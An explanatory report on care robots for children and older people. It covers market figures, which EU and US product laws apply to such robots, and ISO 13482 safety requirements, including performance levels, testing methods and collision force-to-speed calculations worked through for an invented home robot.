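# Safety Standards, Liability and Certification for Childcare and Eldercare Robots

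## Care robots and the vocabulary of product safety

A care robot is a robot that people use to help, carry, watch over or keep company with a child or an older person, at home or in an institution. These robots are subject to product safety standards, machinery and AI law, certification schemes, and the liability rules that decide who pays after an injury. Lawmakers and standards committees wrote most of these rules for machines whose behaviour stays the same after sale. Many newer robots do not fit this assumption, because their behaviour comes from training on data and changes with software updates.

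Governments back care robots mainly because they expect a shortage of carers. Japan will need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, some 570,000 more than it had in 2022, according to the health ministry's policy briefing *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (厚生労働省, 2026). China had about 320 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, and Chen (2026), in *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern*, cites a forecast shortfall of more than five million care workers within five years.

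### Kinds of care robot and their present use

Lifting and transfer aids move a person between bed, wheelchair, toilet and bath. Some are powered braces that the carer wears. Others support the person's weight, like Fuji's Hug, which raises a seated person to standing, or Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that splits so that one half becomes a wheelchair. Chen, writing for a state news portal, describes fetching robots that bring meals and medicines to residents of a care home in Wuzhen, eastern China. Companion and monitoring robots range from Paro, a furry mechanical seal that responds to stroking, to simple sensors that alert staff when someone leaves a bed. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen nursing home had a small walking humanoid called Wukong, made by the Chinese company UBTECH, alongside machines that led tai chi and played Chinese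 chess.

Learning companions for children, such as Miko 3 and Moxie, tell stories, set quizzes and hold conversations. General-purpose home humanoids are meant to do any household chore. Two examples are NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, and SeeLight S1, from Hubei Giga World Robot in Wuhan.

Japan publishes unusually detailed figures on the devices care providers own. The table draws on *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (厚生労働省, 2026), the health ministry's summary of its autumn 2025 survey of providers. The first column of figures covers 2,565 residential facilities, and the other two cover all surveyed providers that had bought the device.

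| Device | Residential facilities that have it | Buyers who no longer use it | Mean price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices | 47.2% | 1.8% | ¥254,000 |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.7% | ¥3,318,000 |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | 18.7% | ¥570,000 |
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 18.8% | ¥394,000 |

Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports a separate survey by Japan's Care Work Foundation, in which 66.7% of residential facilities used a bed sensor every day and 9.1% used a transfer aid. The figure for conversation robots was 1.0% across all types of service. These levels differ from the ministry's because the samples and questions differ, but both surveys rank sensors first, transfer aids second and conversation robots last. Money alone does not explain this pattern, since Japan subsidises a transfer aid up to ¥1 million, against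 ¥300,000 for most other devices, and nearly one buyer in five has still put the machine away.

Home humanoids get far more press than these devices but do far less work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. He estimates that only a few thousand at most do any work and that most of the others went to entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). These figures are one founder's guess, but nothing in the home market contradicts them. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and American deliveries were planned for the end of the year, according to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026). In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as on sale but controlled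 by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Hubei Giga World Robot announced a free trial of SeeLight S1 in 100 households from the third quarter of 2026, according to China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026).

Figures for children's robots are harder to find. Robots that chat with children were exhibited at the 2026 World Robot Conference (王, 2026, *550万护理缺口，养老机器人能填补吗？*), but that is little evidence of how widely they are used in nurseries or bedrooms.

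### The people in their care

Machine designers usually assume a healthy adult user who has read the manual and can step back. Few users of care robots fit that description. Loads that would bruise a younger adult can break an older person's bones or tear her skin. A small child's head is at about the height of a table edge or a robot's gripper. Both children and older people may fail to understand a warning, or may forget it within ten minutes. A person in a lifting sling cannot get away, and someone with dementia may be unable to report what happened, or nobody may believe her.

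Often the resident did not choose the robot either. When Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (厚生労働省) asked providers what had prompted them to buy transfer and mobility aids, 68.3% named a proposal from managers, 49.2% one from care staff and 43.7% a subsidy. The survey did not list residents or their families as a possible answer. Nearly all buyers of transfer aids (94.1%) wanted to reduce strain on their staff. Most (83.4%) also wanted safer transfers for residents, but fewer than half (46.0%) wanted better care.

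Small Korean surveys point to a conflict between care workers and older people over robots. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that 115 nursing-home workers wanted robots most for moving people and helping them walk. Among 104 people aged 65 and over who lived in the community, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies, and 29.8% feared that fewer people would come to see them. The second fear has some basis. The Japanese ministry's briefing lists as a benefit that a transfer aid lets one worker do a job that took two, saving nine minutes each time a resident needs the toilet. But if the transfer goes wrong, there is no second worker to help or to witness what happened.

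### An example robot

The worked examples throughout use one invented robot. It has wheels and one arm, and it works in the flat of an 84-year-old woman with early dementia. Her daughter bought it. The robot moves its wheels and arm using a control policy, a trained program that turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands. The manufacturer, the company that sells the robot under its own name and is responsible for its compliance with the law, trained the policy itself. For speech and for deciding what to do next, the robot uses a general-purpose AI model that the manufacturer bought from a model developer, the company that trained it. Both the policy and the model receive monthly updates. The family is the operator, the party that puts the robot to use. The woman's four-year-old grandson visits often.

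The manufacturer states the robot's intended purpose as fetching household objects, giving reminders and making conversation with an adult at home. This intended purpose largely determines which laws apply. A four-year-old, predictably, will try to ride on the base and hang from the arm. Safety engineers call this foreseeable misuse, and the manufacturer must also plan for it, even though the manual forbids it.

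### From hazard to mark

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. The example robot's hazards include a moving arm, a heavy base at ankle height, a battery that can catch fire, and hot tea in the gripper. In a risk assessment, the manufacturer systematically works through such a list and estimates how bad the harm from each hazard could be and how likely it is.

ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, includes a decision tree for setting how reliable a safety function must be, and the result can depend heavily on the user. The tree has three questions: would the injury be slight or serious, is the person near the hazard rarely or often, and can the person avoid the harm once it begins? Suppose the device that limits the speed of a robot's arm fails. For a fit adult who is often nearby, the answers are slight, often and yes, which lead to "performance level b", or fewer than one dangerous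 failure of the limiter per 100,000 hours of operation. For a woman of 84, the answers are serious, often and no, which lead to level e, or fewer than one per 10 million hours. The permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower for her, although the arm and its movement are the same.

The manufacturer then has to reduce the risk in a set order. It first changes the design, for example with a lighter arm or rounder edges. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) reports that Qiyuan Robotics kept its companion robot Q1 to 88 centimetres and 15 kilograms partly for safety. Next, the manufacturer adds protective devices such as the speed limiter. The limiter is a safety component, which means a physical or software part that is intended to prevent or reduce danger and whose failure could hurt someone. Finally, the manufacturer adds warnings about any remaining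 risk. Warnings do very little to protect these users, so nearly all the risk reduction has to come from the design and the protective devices.

A standard is a technical document that sets numerical limits, such as how heavy or fast a robot may be, and the methods for testing them. A committee of experts agrees on it, and a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes it. ISO 13482 is the standard for robots that assist people. A standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. A legal requirement binds everyone who sells the product, but EU product law usually states it in general terms, for instance that a machine must not endanger people when used as intended or misused in foreseeable ways.

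When the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows the standard gains a presumption that its product meets the legal requirement the standard covers. A manufacturer may prove safety some other way, but few want to, since they must then make the whole case themselves.

Conformity assessment is the procedure a manufacturer uses to show, before sale, that a product meets the law. For many products, the manufacturer does this alone, testing the product and keeping a technical file that authorities can demand. For others, the law requires a notified body to take part. This is an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised for the task. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, which states that the product meets all applicable EU law, and puts the CE mark on the robot. It may sell the robot in the EU only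 after completing these steps. Other countries arrange the steps differently, and some omit several.

The CE mark is the manufacturer's own claim that a product meets the legal requirements. People often take it for official approval, but in most cases no official has seen the product. A certificate confirms that an outside body examined something, usually a sample of one model, against a named standard or legal requirement. The example robot could therefore have a genuine certificate for its battery and still be unlawful to sell, or be lawful with no certificate at all if the law doesn't require a notified body. The declaration matters most legally because it covers the whole product and names the company responsible for it.

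### Written rules and trained models

All of this works best when someone can predict what the machine will do. In a rule-based robot, an engineer has written every rule, such as "stop the arm if the force at the wrist passes a set limit." A second engineer can read that rule, check the limit and test what happens on either side of it. The program may contain mistakes, but they are in the text, where a reviewer can hope to find them.

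Learned behaviour comes from training on data. The makers of the example robot's control policy showed it many recordings of arms picking up cups, and a training procedure adjusted millions of internal numbers until the policy's movements resembled the recordings. The policy contains no written rule for a child under the arm. What the robot does in that situation depends on how the scene resembles its training data, and nobody can work that out by inspecting the numbers. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes newer models that predict the next small piece of action from images and words, much as a chatbot predicts text. One example is a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it has not worked out what will happen next. The paper also describes a persistent "reality gap", in which models trained in simulation often act differently in a real room.

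Learning helps robots cope with the variety of homes. Factories have fixed routes and steady lighting, whereas in a home the chairs move and the cup is in the kitchen one day and the bedroom the next. Nobody could write rules for every flat. SeeLight S1's developers advertise its freedom from "preset routes or rigid scripts" and say it keeps learning in daily use. Most trained robots change only when they are updated, but their behaviour is still learned.

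Safety engineers have to assess a large trained model by sampling its behaviour rather than by reading its code. If a robot runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10 million hours, the tester needs 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take a hundred robots 34 years of running day and night. For a speed limiter, engineers can calculate such a figure from the known failure rates of its parts and the way the circuit combines them, but there is no settled equivalent for large trained models. Strictly, each monthly update also resets the count to zero, because the robot in the flat no longer runs the policy that was tested. Perlo and colleagues conclude that continuous learning and high autonomy strain existing methods of safety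 testing, and these figures support that conclusion.

Manufacturers sensibly try to leave the trained model out of the safety case as far as they can. They put a small program with written rules between the model and the motors, and it limits speed or force whatever the model commands. This can work well for collisions, and research has concentrated on such physical dangers. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or with ethical and social effects. But a limit on force does not stop a robot from gently handing a woman her tablets a second time, or assuring her that her late husband will be home for supper.

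## Machine, toy, medical device or appliance: which rules apply

EU product law has no category for robots, so a manufacturer must work out which law applies to a care robot before it can show that the robot complies. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than human or animal effort. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that robots normally fit this definition. They therefore count as machinery unless the regulation excludes them or a more specific EU law covers their risks.

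Which rules apply to a robot depends mostly on the purpose its manufacturer states, so the same arm on the same base could fall into different categories. A robot that treats a condition or compensates for a disability is a medical device, and one that children play with is a toy. Household appliances fall under electrical or radio law. Most other robots are machinery.

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive in January 2027, so robots sold before then still fall under the directive. The two laws classify most products the same way, but they differ on household appliances, which affects home robots.

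### Medical devices

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating or alleviating disease or compensating for an injury or disability. Helping with old age is not one of these purposes, so a robot that helps "older people" around the house need not be a medical device. A robot meant to compensate for a tremor or failing memory probably is one.

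The label, instructions and sales material determine a product's intended purpose, so a household gadget can become a medical device because of how it is advertised, but not because of how buyers use it. In *Brain Products* (2012), a dispute over a machine that records brain signals, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a machine is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical use.

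The manufacturer of a medical device must carry out a clinical evaluation, gathering evidence that the device does what the manufacturer claims and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer must also monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents. The device's risk class determines whether an independent organisation, called a notified body, must check any of this before sale. Patient hoists and wheelchairs normally belong to class I, the lowest of four, and their manufacturers assess them without a notified body, so a transfer robot can be a medical device that no independent body has examined. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa or higher, where a notified body must take part.

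According to the European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, medical device law governs how a manufacturer assesses and sells a medical robot. The robot must also meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than those in medical device law.

### Toys

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), the new Toy Safety Regulation, covers products for play by children under 14, even if play is not their only use, so a robot that also teaches spelling can be a toy. A product counts as a toy if a parent or supervisor could reasonably assume, from its functions, size and other characteristics, that it is for play. A small, furry, talking robot would probably be a toy even if the manufacturer labelled it a "family assistant".

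Where a robot is used can change which rules apply. The regulation excludes products for educational use in schools or other teaching settings under an adult instructor. A talking robot sold to parents is a toy, but the manufacturer of an identical robot for supervised nursery lessons could argue that it is not. If that argument succeeded, the robot would be machinery if it moved, while children using one that only talked would be protected mainly by radio equipment law and general product safety law.

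The new EU toy safety regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of its duties apply only from 1 August 2030. Until then, manufacturers follow the Toy Safety Directive of 2009. The European Commission's page on that directive lists general health and safety risks and physical, mechanical, flammability, chemical, electrical, hygiene and radioactivity risks. Shops may keep selling toys that reached the market under the directive before 1 August 2030.

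The regulation's binding articles cover mental health at most in general terms. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede those articles, calls on manufacturers to consider the health risks of digitally connected toys, including risks to mental health "where appropriate". The article on safety assessments lists the same physical and chemical hazards as before and omits mental health, though it does require manufacturers of AI or connected toys to take account of children's particular vulnerabilities. A toy must also not endanger its users' "safety or health", which could cover a companion that makes a lonely child more withdrawn. But an authority would have to rely on that general clause, without a specific limit or test.

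On AI, lawmakers chose not to write any particular toy requirements and left those hazards to the AI Act.

A toy manufacturer may do its own conformity assessment if harmonised standards cover every relevant safety requirement identified in its safety assessment. Otherwise a notified body must examine the toy's design. This could reward manufacturers for identifying fewer hazards. If no standard covers emotional dependence, for example, a company that records it as a hazard may have to pay for an outside examination, while a competitor that leaves it out may not have to. One recital, however, mentions only the regulation's "particular" requirements, which concern matters such as sharp edges and toxic chemicals. On that narrower reading, emotional dependence would never make a notified body's examination necessary.

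### Household appliances

Article 2 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use which are not electrically operated furniture". The exclusion applies only if the appliance falls under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive.

The second of those laws is new to the exclusion. In the older Machinery Directive, as consolidated by the European Union (2019), the exclusion covered only appliances subject to low-voltage law, which starts at 50 volts for alternating current and 75 volts for direct current. A robot with a 48-volt battery falls below that range, so it generally remained machinery, although a built-in mains charger could complicate this. Under the new wording, an appliance can also be excluded because it has Wi-Fi. Recital 18 of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council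 on machinery* (2023) gives the washing machine as its example, but the same wording may also exclude battery-powered home robots that have Wi-Fi.

Radio equipment law requires products to protect people's health and safety, but it lacks machinery law's detailed list of requirements. Machinery law, for example, prohibits a machine from dropping what it is holding when its power or network connection fails, which is important if a robot is carrying hot tea.

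It is unclear whether a home robot is a "household appliance" because the Machinery Regulation does not define the term. The European Commission's guide to the older directive limits it to housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning, heating, cooling and cooking, but also includes hair dryers and shavers. Garden machinery, power tools for home repairs, and powered beds and chairs remain machinery. Based on this list, there is a fair case for treating a humanoid sold to wash dishes and clean floors as an appliance, but a weak one for a robot that fetches objects, gives reminders and talks. Oddly, the humanoid may therefore face fewer requirements, even though it can do more and so can go wrong in more ways.

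The exclusion also depends on the customer. The guide limits "domestic use" to private people at home, so a cleaning robot built for care homes counts as machinery even if a similar one built for families does not.

No official guidance settles which rules apply to home robots. The Commission is writing a guide to the new Machinery Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a compliance company's running account of the work, listed four published chapters by 11 November 2026, on cybersecurity, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. Drafts on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished. Even a finished guide would not bind the courts. A careful manufacturer will probably treat its home robot as machinery, since doing more than the law requires costs less than recalling robots sold under the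 wrong law.

### Machinery and the limits of ISO 13482

A robot that still falls under machinery law after these tests usually needs no outside assessor. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, set out the exceptions in draft minutes from April. An outside assessor, called a notified body, must take part in assessing products listed in Part A of the regulation's first annex. These include machinery whose safety functions rely on "self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define this term, but it refers to behaviour that machine learning can alter. Manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

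The main standard for care robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), still the current edition in June 2026. It covers robots that improve users' quality of life "irrespective of age or capability", but excludes robot toys and robots that are medical devices. It therefore does not apply to most robots sold as children's playmates, or to a lifting robot whose manufacturer sells it as a medical device.

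ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the second edition, keeps both exclusions and adds one for cleaning robots that have their own standards. It also states that it contains no requirements for transporting people. This could leave a gap for transfer robots sold as ordinary machinery, depending on whether moving someone from a bed to a chair counts as transport. The draft is clearer than EU law on robots with several uses, because it applies if any intended use falls within its scope. The EU's appliance exclusion has no such rule, so the status of a robot that vacuums floors and steadies someone walking to the bathroom is unclear.

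### The American counterpart

American law also begins with intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The agency can infer that intention from the product's label, its advertising and the way the company sells it. FDA regulations list powered patient lifts as medical devices.

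The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates most other home robots as consumer products, but does not approve them before they go on sale. If a product is made primarily for children aged 12 or under, a laboratory that the commission accepts must test it against the applicable children's safety rules, and the manufacturer or importer must issue a certificate based on the results.

### Three robots classified

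A talking companion for a five-year-old is a toy if its manufacturer sells it to families. It is still a toy if the manufacturer calls it "educational", unless it is for lessons under an adult instructor.

A bed-transfer robot for people who cannot stand is normally a medical device because it compensates for a disability. Its manufacturer might instead present it as a work aid that protects carers' backs, which is what nearly all Japanese buyers of transfer aids said they wanted. The Commission's guide leaves some room for this argument, since it treats powered beds as machinery unless they serve a medical purpose. But the argument is strained because the robot's main task is to move people who cannot move themselves.

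The example robot's intended purpose does not mention a disability, so it is not a medical device. The grandson may play with it, but a parent would not reasonably assume that a wheeled machine with an arm was made for play, so it is not a toy. It does little housekeeping in the guide's sense, so it is probably machinery rather than an appliance, though the exclusion's boundary is unclear.

| Robot | EU category | Who assesses it before sale in the EU | Does ISO 13482 apply? | US category |
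|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking companion for a five-year-old | Toy | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body | No | Children's product |
| Bed-transfer robot | Medical device, normally class I | The manufacturer | No | Medical device |
| Example robot | Machinery, unless it counts as a household appliance | The manufacturer; a notified body too if a safety function is self-evolving | Yes | Consumer product |

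In the EU, robots that only talk are the most likely to need an independent examination, while a robot that lifts a frail person out of bed normally doesn't need one.

### "Not for care use"

Suppose the example robot's manual also contains the sentence "Not for the care or supervision of children or of adults who need assistance," but the advertisements show a white-haired woman taking a cup from the gripper. The daughter sees the advertisements, buys the robot for her mother and never reads that page of the manual.

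The sentence does little to reduce the manufacturer's duties on physical safety, since Article 8 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation extends them to foreseeable conditions of use. A recital adds that manufacturers should allow for consumers' lack of knowledge and experience. An older buyer with a visiting grandchild is easy to foresee, so the arm and base must be safe around both of them. Similarly, under the European Commission's guide, a manufacturer's statement on whether an appliance is for domestic or commercial use "must accurately reflect the foreseeable use of the product".

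The European Union's new toy regulation forbids certain standard warnings when they contradict a toy's intended or foreseeable use, because lawmakers wanted to stop manufacturers from using warnings to avoid safety requirements. For example, a company cannot escape the rules on small parts by printing "not for children under three" on a baby's rattle. Machinery law has no matching ban on writing "not for eldercare" on a robot that is plainly aimed at older people.

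The disclaimer does help the manufacturer with classification. Foreseeable use affects how safe a machine must be, but it does not make the machine a medical device. By disclaiming care, the manufacturer avoids having to produce clinical evidence that the robot provides care effectively.

This matters because machinery law mainly covers harm that a machine causes, while much of the harm in care comes from a failure to help. If the woman falls in the bathroom and the robot carries on tidying the kitchen, it has not struck, crushed or burned anyone. A manufacturer that sold the robot to monitor a medical condition would need evidence that it detected problems, but a manufacturer that disclaims all care can sell the same robot without that evidence.

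A company selling a general-purpose machine has a reasonable case for disclaimers, because it cannot test the machine for every job that buyers might invent. Nobody expects a phone manufacturer to prove that its phone works as a baby monitor. The same argument applies to a robot sold to busy professionals for their laundry, but it is much weaker when the advertisements show frail people, the software offers medication reminders, or the company's own records show that many customers are buying for their parents.

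Home humanoids will be harder to classify because "any household chore" has no obvious limit and could include helping someone out of an armchair. The toy test could work well here, with the law holding manufacturers to what a family would reasonably assume from the robot's functions and marketing. EU law currently protects such assumptions more clearly for toys than for care robots.

### Robots in place of staff

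Product law mostly governs what a manufacturer may sell, while care licensing governs what a nursery or care home does once it has bought the product. Licensing rules on staffing are usually written in terms of people. In England, care providers must deploy enough suitably qualified, competent, skilled and experienced staff, and nurseries need at least one member of staff for every three children under two and one for every five two-year-olds. A robot cannot count towards these nursery ratios, but the staffing rules do not stop a nursery from putting one in the room in addition to the required staff, and they do not set a standard for what it may do there.

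Japan goes further by letting technology replace some staff time. Since 2021, it has allowed certain nursing homes to run with fewer night staff if they install monitoring devices for every resident. Since 2024, it has allowed some private care homes that use several such technologies to employ the equivalent of 0.9 care and nursing staff for every three residents, instead of the usual minimum of one. These private homes must first try the arrangement for at least three months and show with data that they have maintained the quality of care and reduced the burden on staff.

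This approach is sensible because it tests the result in the building where residents live. But its conditions mostly concern the home's overall performance. They do not establish whether a particular device can do the work of the missing tenth of a carer, and a three-month average could easily miss a rare failure at night.

EU countries could adopt similar conditions. Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation allows them to make rules to protect people while machinery is in use, as long as the rules do not allow changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation. For example, a care-home licence could require a staff member to be within earshot whenever a robot lifts a resident.

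No such licence covers the 84-year-old woman's flat. Her daughter can go to work at eight and leave her with the robot until six, and no inspector will ask who is looking after her.

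## Collisions, falls and lifting: what ISO 13482 requires and how it is tested

While the daughter is at work, the woman's protection from blows and falls depends on how the manufacturer designed and tested the robot. The main standard, ISO 13482 (2014), covers one family of machines, so it overrides the general machinery standards where they differ.

The 2014 edition focuses on three types of robot. A mobile servant robot, like the example robot, moves around and handles objects or exchanges information. A physical assistant robot supplements a person's abilities. The user may wear it, like an exoskeleton, or hold on to it, like a powered walking frame. A person carrier robot transports people to a destination.

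For each hazard, the standard follows the usual order of safe design first, then safeguards, then information for the user. If the example robot could tip over while lifting a full kettle, the manufacturer should widen the base before adding a sensor that limits the arm's reach, and rely on a weight limit in the manual only for the risk that remains.

The 2014 edition also lists hazards that manufacturers should look for with special care, including wrong decisions by the robot, differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, and people who move unexpectedly, such as by jumping in front of it. A manufacturer that follows the standard must therefore consider young children near the robot, such as a user's four-year-old grandson.

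ISO 13482 gives manufacturers little help in deciding how hard a robot may bump into a person. When ISO published the 2014 edition, there were no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions. Manufacturers must devise their own methods of estimating risk, case by case, and whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and the intended use. The standard defines "allowed contact" as any touching that the manufacturer permits, and the definition does not mention the wishes of the person being touched.

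### The second edition

A second edition of ISO 13482, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is nearly finished. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, and its catalogue still listed the draft as awaiting approval in June 2026. There is no sign that ISO has published it since.

The new title reflects a wider scope. According to ISO's 2024 draft, the second edition covers service robots in general, including those that professionals use. It drops the clauses on person carriers and adds others on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. It also has a long, separate clause on wearable robots, covering injuries from putting the robot on, from assistance that bends a joint too far, and from movements not synchronised with the wearer's.

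That draft defines a "low-power wearable robot" as one that its user can overpower, so whether a device qualifies can depend on who wears it. A powered brace that a 35-year-old nurse can easily hold back might be too strong for an 84-year-old resident.

According to the 2014 edition, later editions might include fuller numerical data for children, older people and pregnant women. The 2024 draft no longer mentions this, and its list of main changes includes no such data. Both editions refer to ISO 13855, which engineers use to calculate how far away a sensor must detect someone. The calculation assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If a robot takes half a second to stop, an adult walking towards it at that speed covers 0.8 metres before it stops, while a child running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres. A footnote in both editions tells manufacturers to consider whether such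 figures suit older people and children, but gives no alternatives.

### How reliable a safety function must be

A safety function is something the robot's controls must do to keep people safe, such as stopping the base when its bumper touches someone. The table shows every branch of the ISO 13849-1 decision tree, which assigns each safety function a performance level from a to e.

| Possible injury | Time near the hazard | Can the person avoid harm? | Required level | Dangerous failures allowed |
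|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or short | Yes | a | Under 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Slight | Rare or short | Hardly | b | Under 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Yes | b | Under 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Hardly | c | Under 1 in 330,000 hours |
| Serious | Rare or short | Yes | c | Under 1 in 330,000 hours |
| Serious | Rare or short | Hardly | d | Under 1 in 1 million hours |
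| Serious | Frequent or long | Yes | d | Under 1 in 1 million hours |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Hardly | e | Under 1 in 10 million hours |

The example robot's bumper stop needs level e, like the arm's speed limiter, because if it fails, the base could knock the woman over and break her hip.

A bumper switch, its electronics and the device that cuts power to the wheels form a chain. If this chain fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, that is about 1.1 failures per million hours, which reaches only level c. Engineers usually fit two chains that monitor each other. If they detect 99% of dangerous faults, the rate falls to about 0.025 per million hours, well within level e. The engineers must also show that a single event, such as spilled tea, is unlikely to disable both chains.

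The answers in the table are judgements, and they affect the cost of the robot. A manufacturer might argue that the base moves slowly enough for the woman to get out of its way, which would lower the requirement to level d and allow ten times as many failures. ISO's 2024 draft leaves less to the manufacturer, at least on paper, with a binding annex of about 17 pages on the required performance of safety functions.

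A performance level mainly describes how rarely the controls break down. A camera with no faults can still fail to recognise a child under a blanket, so engineers need other evidence to rule that out.

### Wrong decisions and mental stress

The example robot can also cause harm while every part of it works properly, for instance by fetching the wrong box of tablets. Clause 5.12 of the 2014 edition requires manufacturers to ensure that wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk. They can do this by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the damage a wrong one can do.

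For the tablets, limiting the damage is much better. The manufacturer could mark each box with a code that the robot must scan, or prevent the robot from opening the medicine cupboard. Asking the user to confirm uncertain decisions is a common safeguard, but a woman with dementia may say yes to the wrong box.

Some of a robot's wrong decisions cause harm only later. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) that a litter-picking robot could collect someone's medical supplies by mistake. A home robot that tidies away a walking stick creates a similar danger without touching anyone.

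Both editions also have a clause on mental stress, which they group with physical stress and posture under ergonomics. This grouping fits a robot that startles people by approaching from behind, but less clearly fits one whose company leads a widow to stop phoning her friends. The 2024 draft covers mental stress and autonomous decisions in about a page each.

### How testers check a robot

The technical report ISO/TR 23482-1 describes test methods for robots covered by ISO 13482. Testers measure noise, surface temperature and the voltage on parts a user could touch. They check whether the robot stays upright on slopes and uneven floors, whether it stops for obstacles, and how hard it hits an instrumented target. For wearable robots, they also examine stress on the skin. The manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings from its own risk assessment and may use other methods. ISO also publishes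 an application guide for manufacturers with little experience in risk assessment.

German trials of three service robots show what such testing involves. Memmesheimer and colleagues evaluated a talking robot in a library and cleaning robots in a park and a pedestrian underpass. None was a care robot, but the park robot shared its space with children, so safety experts built two test objects to represent a five-year-old. The "standing" child was a narrow post one metre tall, and the "squatting" child was a cylinder 50 centimetres high and 30 centimetres wide. The testers covered them in denim or in a dark cloth that reflects little light, because a sensor may detect one fabric and miss the other.

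The park robot's camera detected the test objects in most trials but missed a thin chrome pipe that represented the leg of a barbecue. A metal walking stick could be just as hard to detect indoors. The camera was not certified for safety use, so only the bumper counted as a protective device. The testers drove the robot at 0.3 metres per second into four measuring devices, with springs of different stiffness to imitate different parts of the body, and recorded the force over time.

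The robot also moved faster when a person controlled it remotely, fast enough to exceed the acceptable impact force. Home humanoids sometimes rely on remote operators, so a speed limit must also apply during remote control to protect people in the home.

### How fast a robot may touch someone

The contact limits that engineers most often use come not from ISO 13482 but from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for factory robots that work beside people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) that ISO has since copied these limits unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot systems.

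The limits are based on a study in which University of Mainz researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The specification permits at least twice as much force for an impact lasting less than half a second as for slow, sustained contact. On the chest, the limits are 280 newtons for an impact and 140 for sustained contact.

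Engineers then convert the force into a speed. They treat the robot and the part of the body it hits as two masses, *m_R* and *m_H*, with a spring of stiffness *k* between them to represent the flesh. During the collision, both masses come to move at the same speed, and at that moment the spring is at its most compressed. The energy stored in it is ½μ*v*², where *v* is the speed of approach and μ is the combined effect of the two masses:

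μ = (1/*m_H* + 1/*m_R*)⁻¹

A spring compressed by a force *F* stores energy *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

*v* = *F*/√(μ*k*)

For the chest, the specification sets *k* at 25 newtons per millimetre and *m_H* at 40 kilograms. It estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 18 kilograms of moving parts and a one-kilogram load has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. μ is then 8 kilograms, and the permitted speed is about 0.63 metres per second.

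The table compares this result with three other cases. The specification contains no limits for children, so the child's figures are only an illustration, based on an assumed effective mass of 8 kilograms and half the adult force limit. The last row assumes that the whole example robot weighs 60 kilograms and drives into a standing adult's shin.

| Contact | *F* (N) | *k* (N/mm) | μ (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) |
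|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits adult's chest, adult free to move | 280 | 25 | 8 | 0.63 |
| Arm hits adult's chest, back against a chair | 280 | 25 | 10 | 0.56 |
| Arm hits child's chest | 140 | 25 | 4.4 | 0.42 |
| Base hits adult's lower leg | 260 | 60 | 33 | 0.18 |

In these examples, the base must move more slowly than the arm because it is heavier and a shin has little padding. A foam bumper with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre would raise the permitted speed at the shin to about 0.49 metres per second, provided the foam could compress by 26 millimetres. The practical reason for putting safe design first is that a change like this softens impacts and also makes the robot more useful by letting it move faster.

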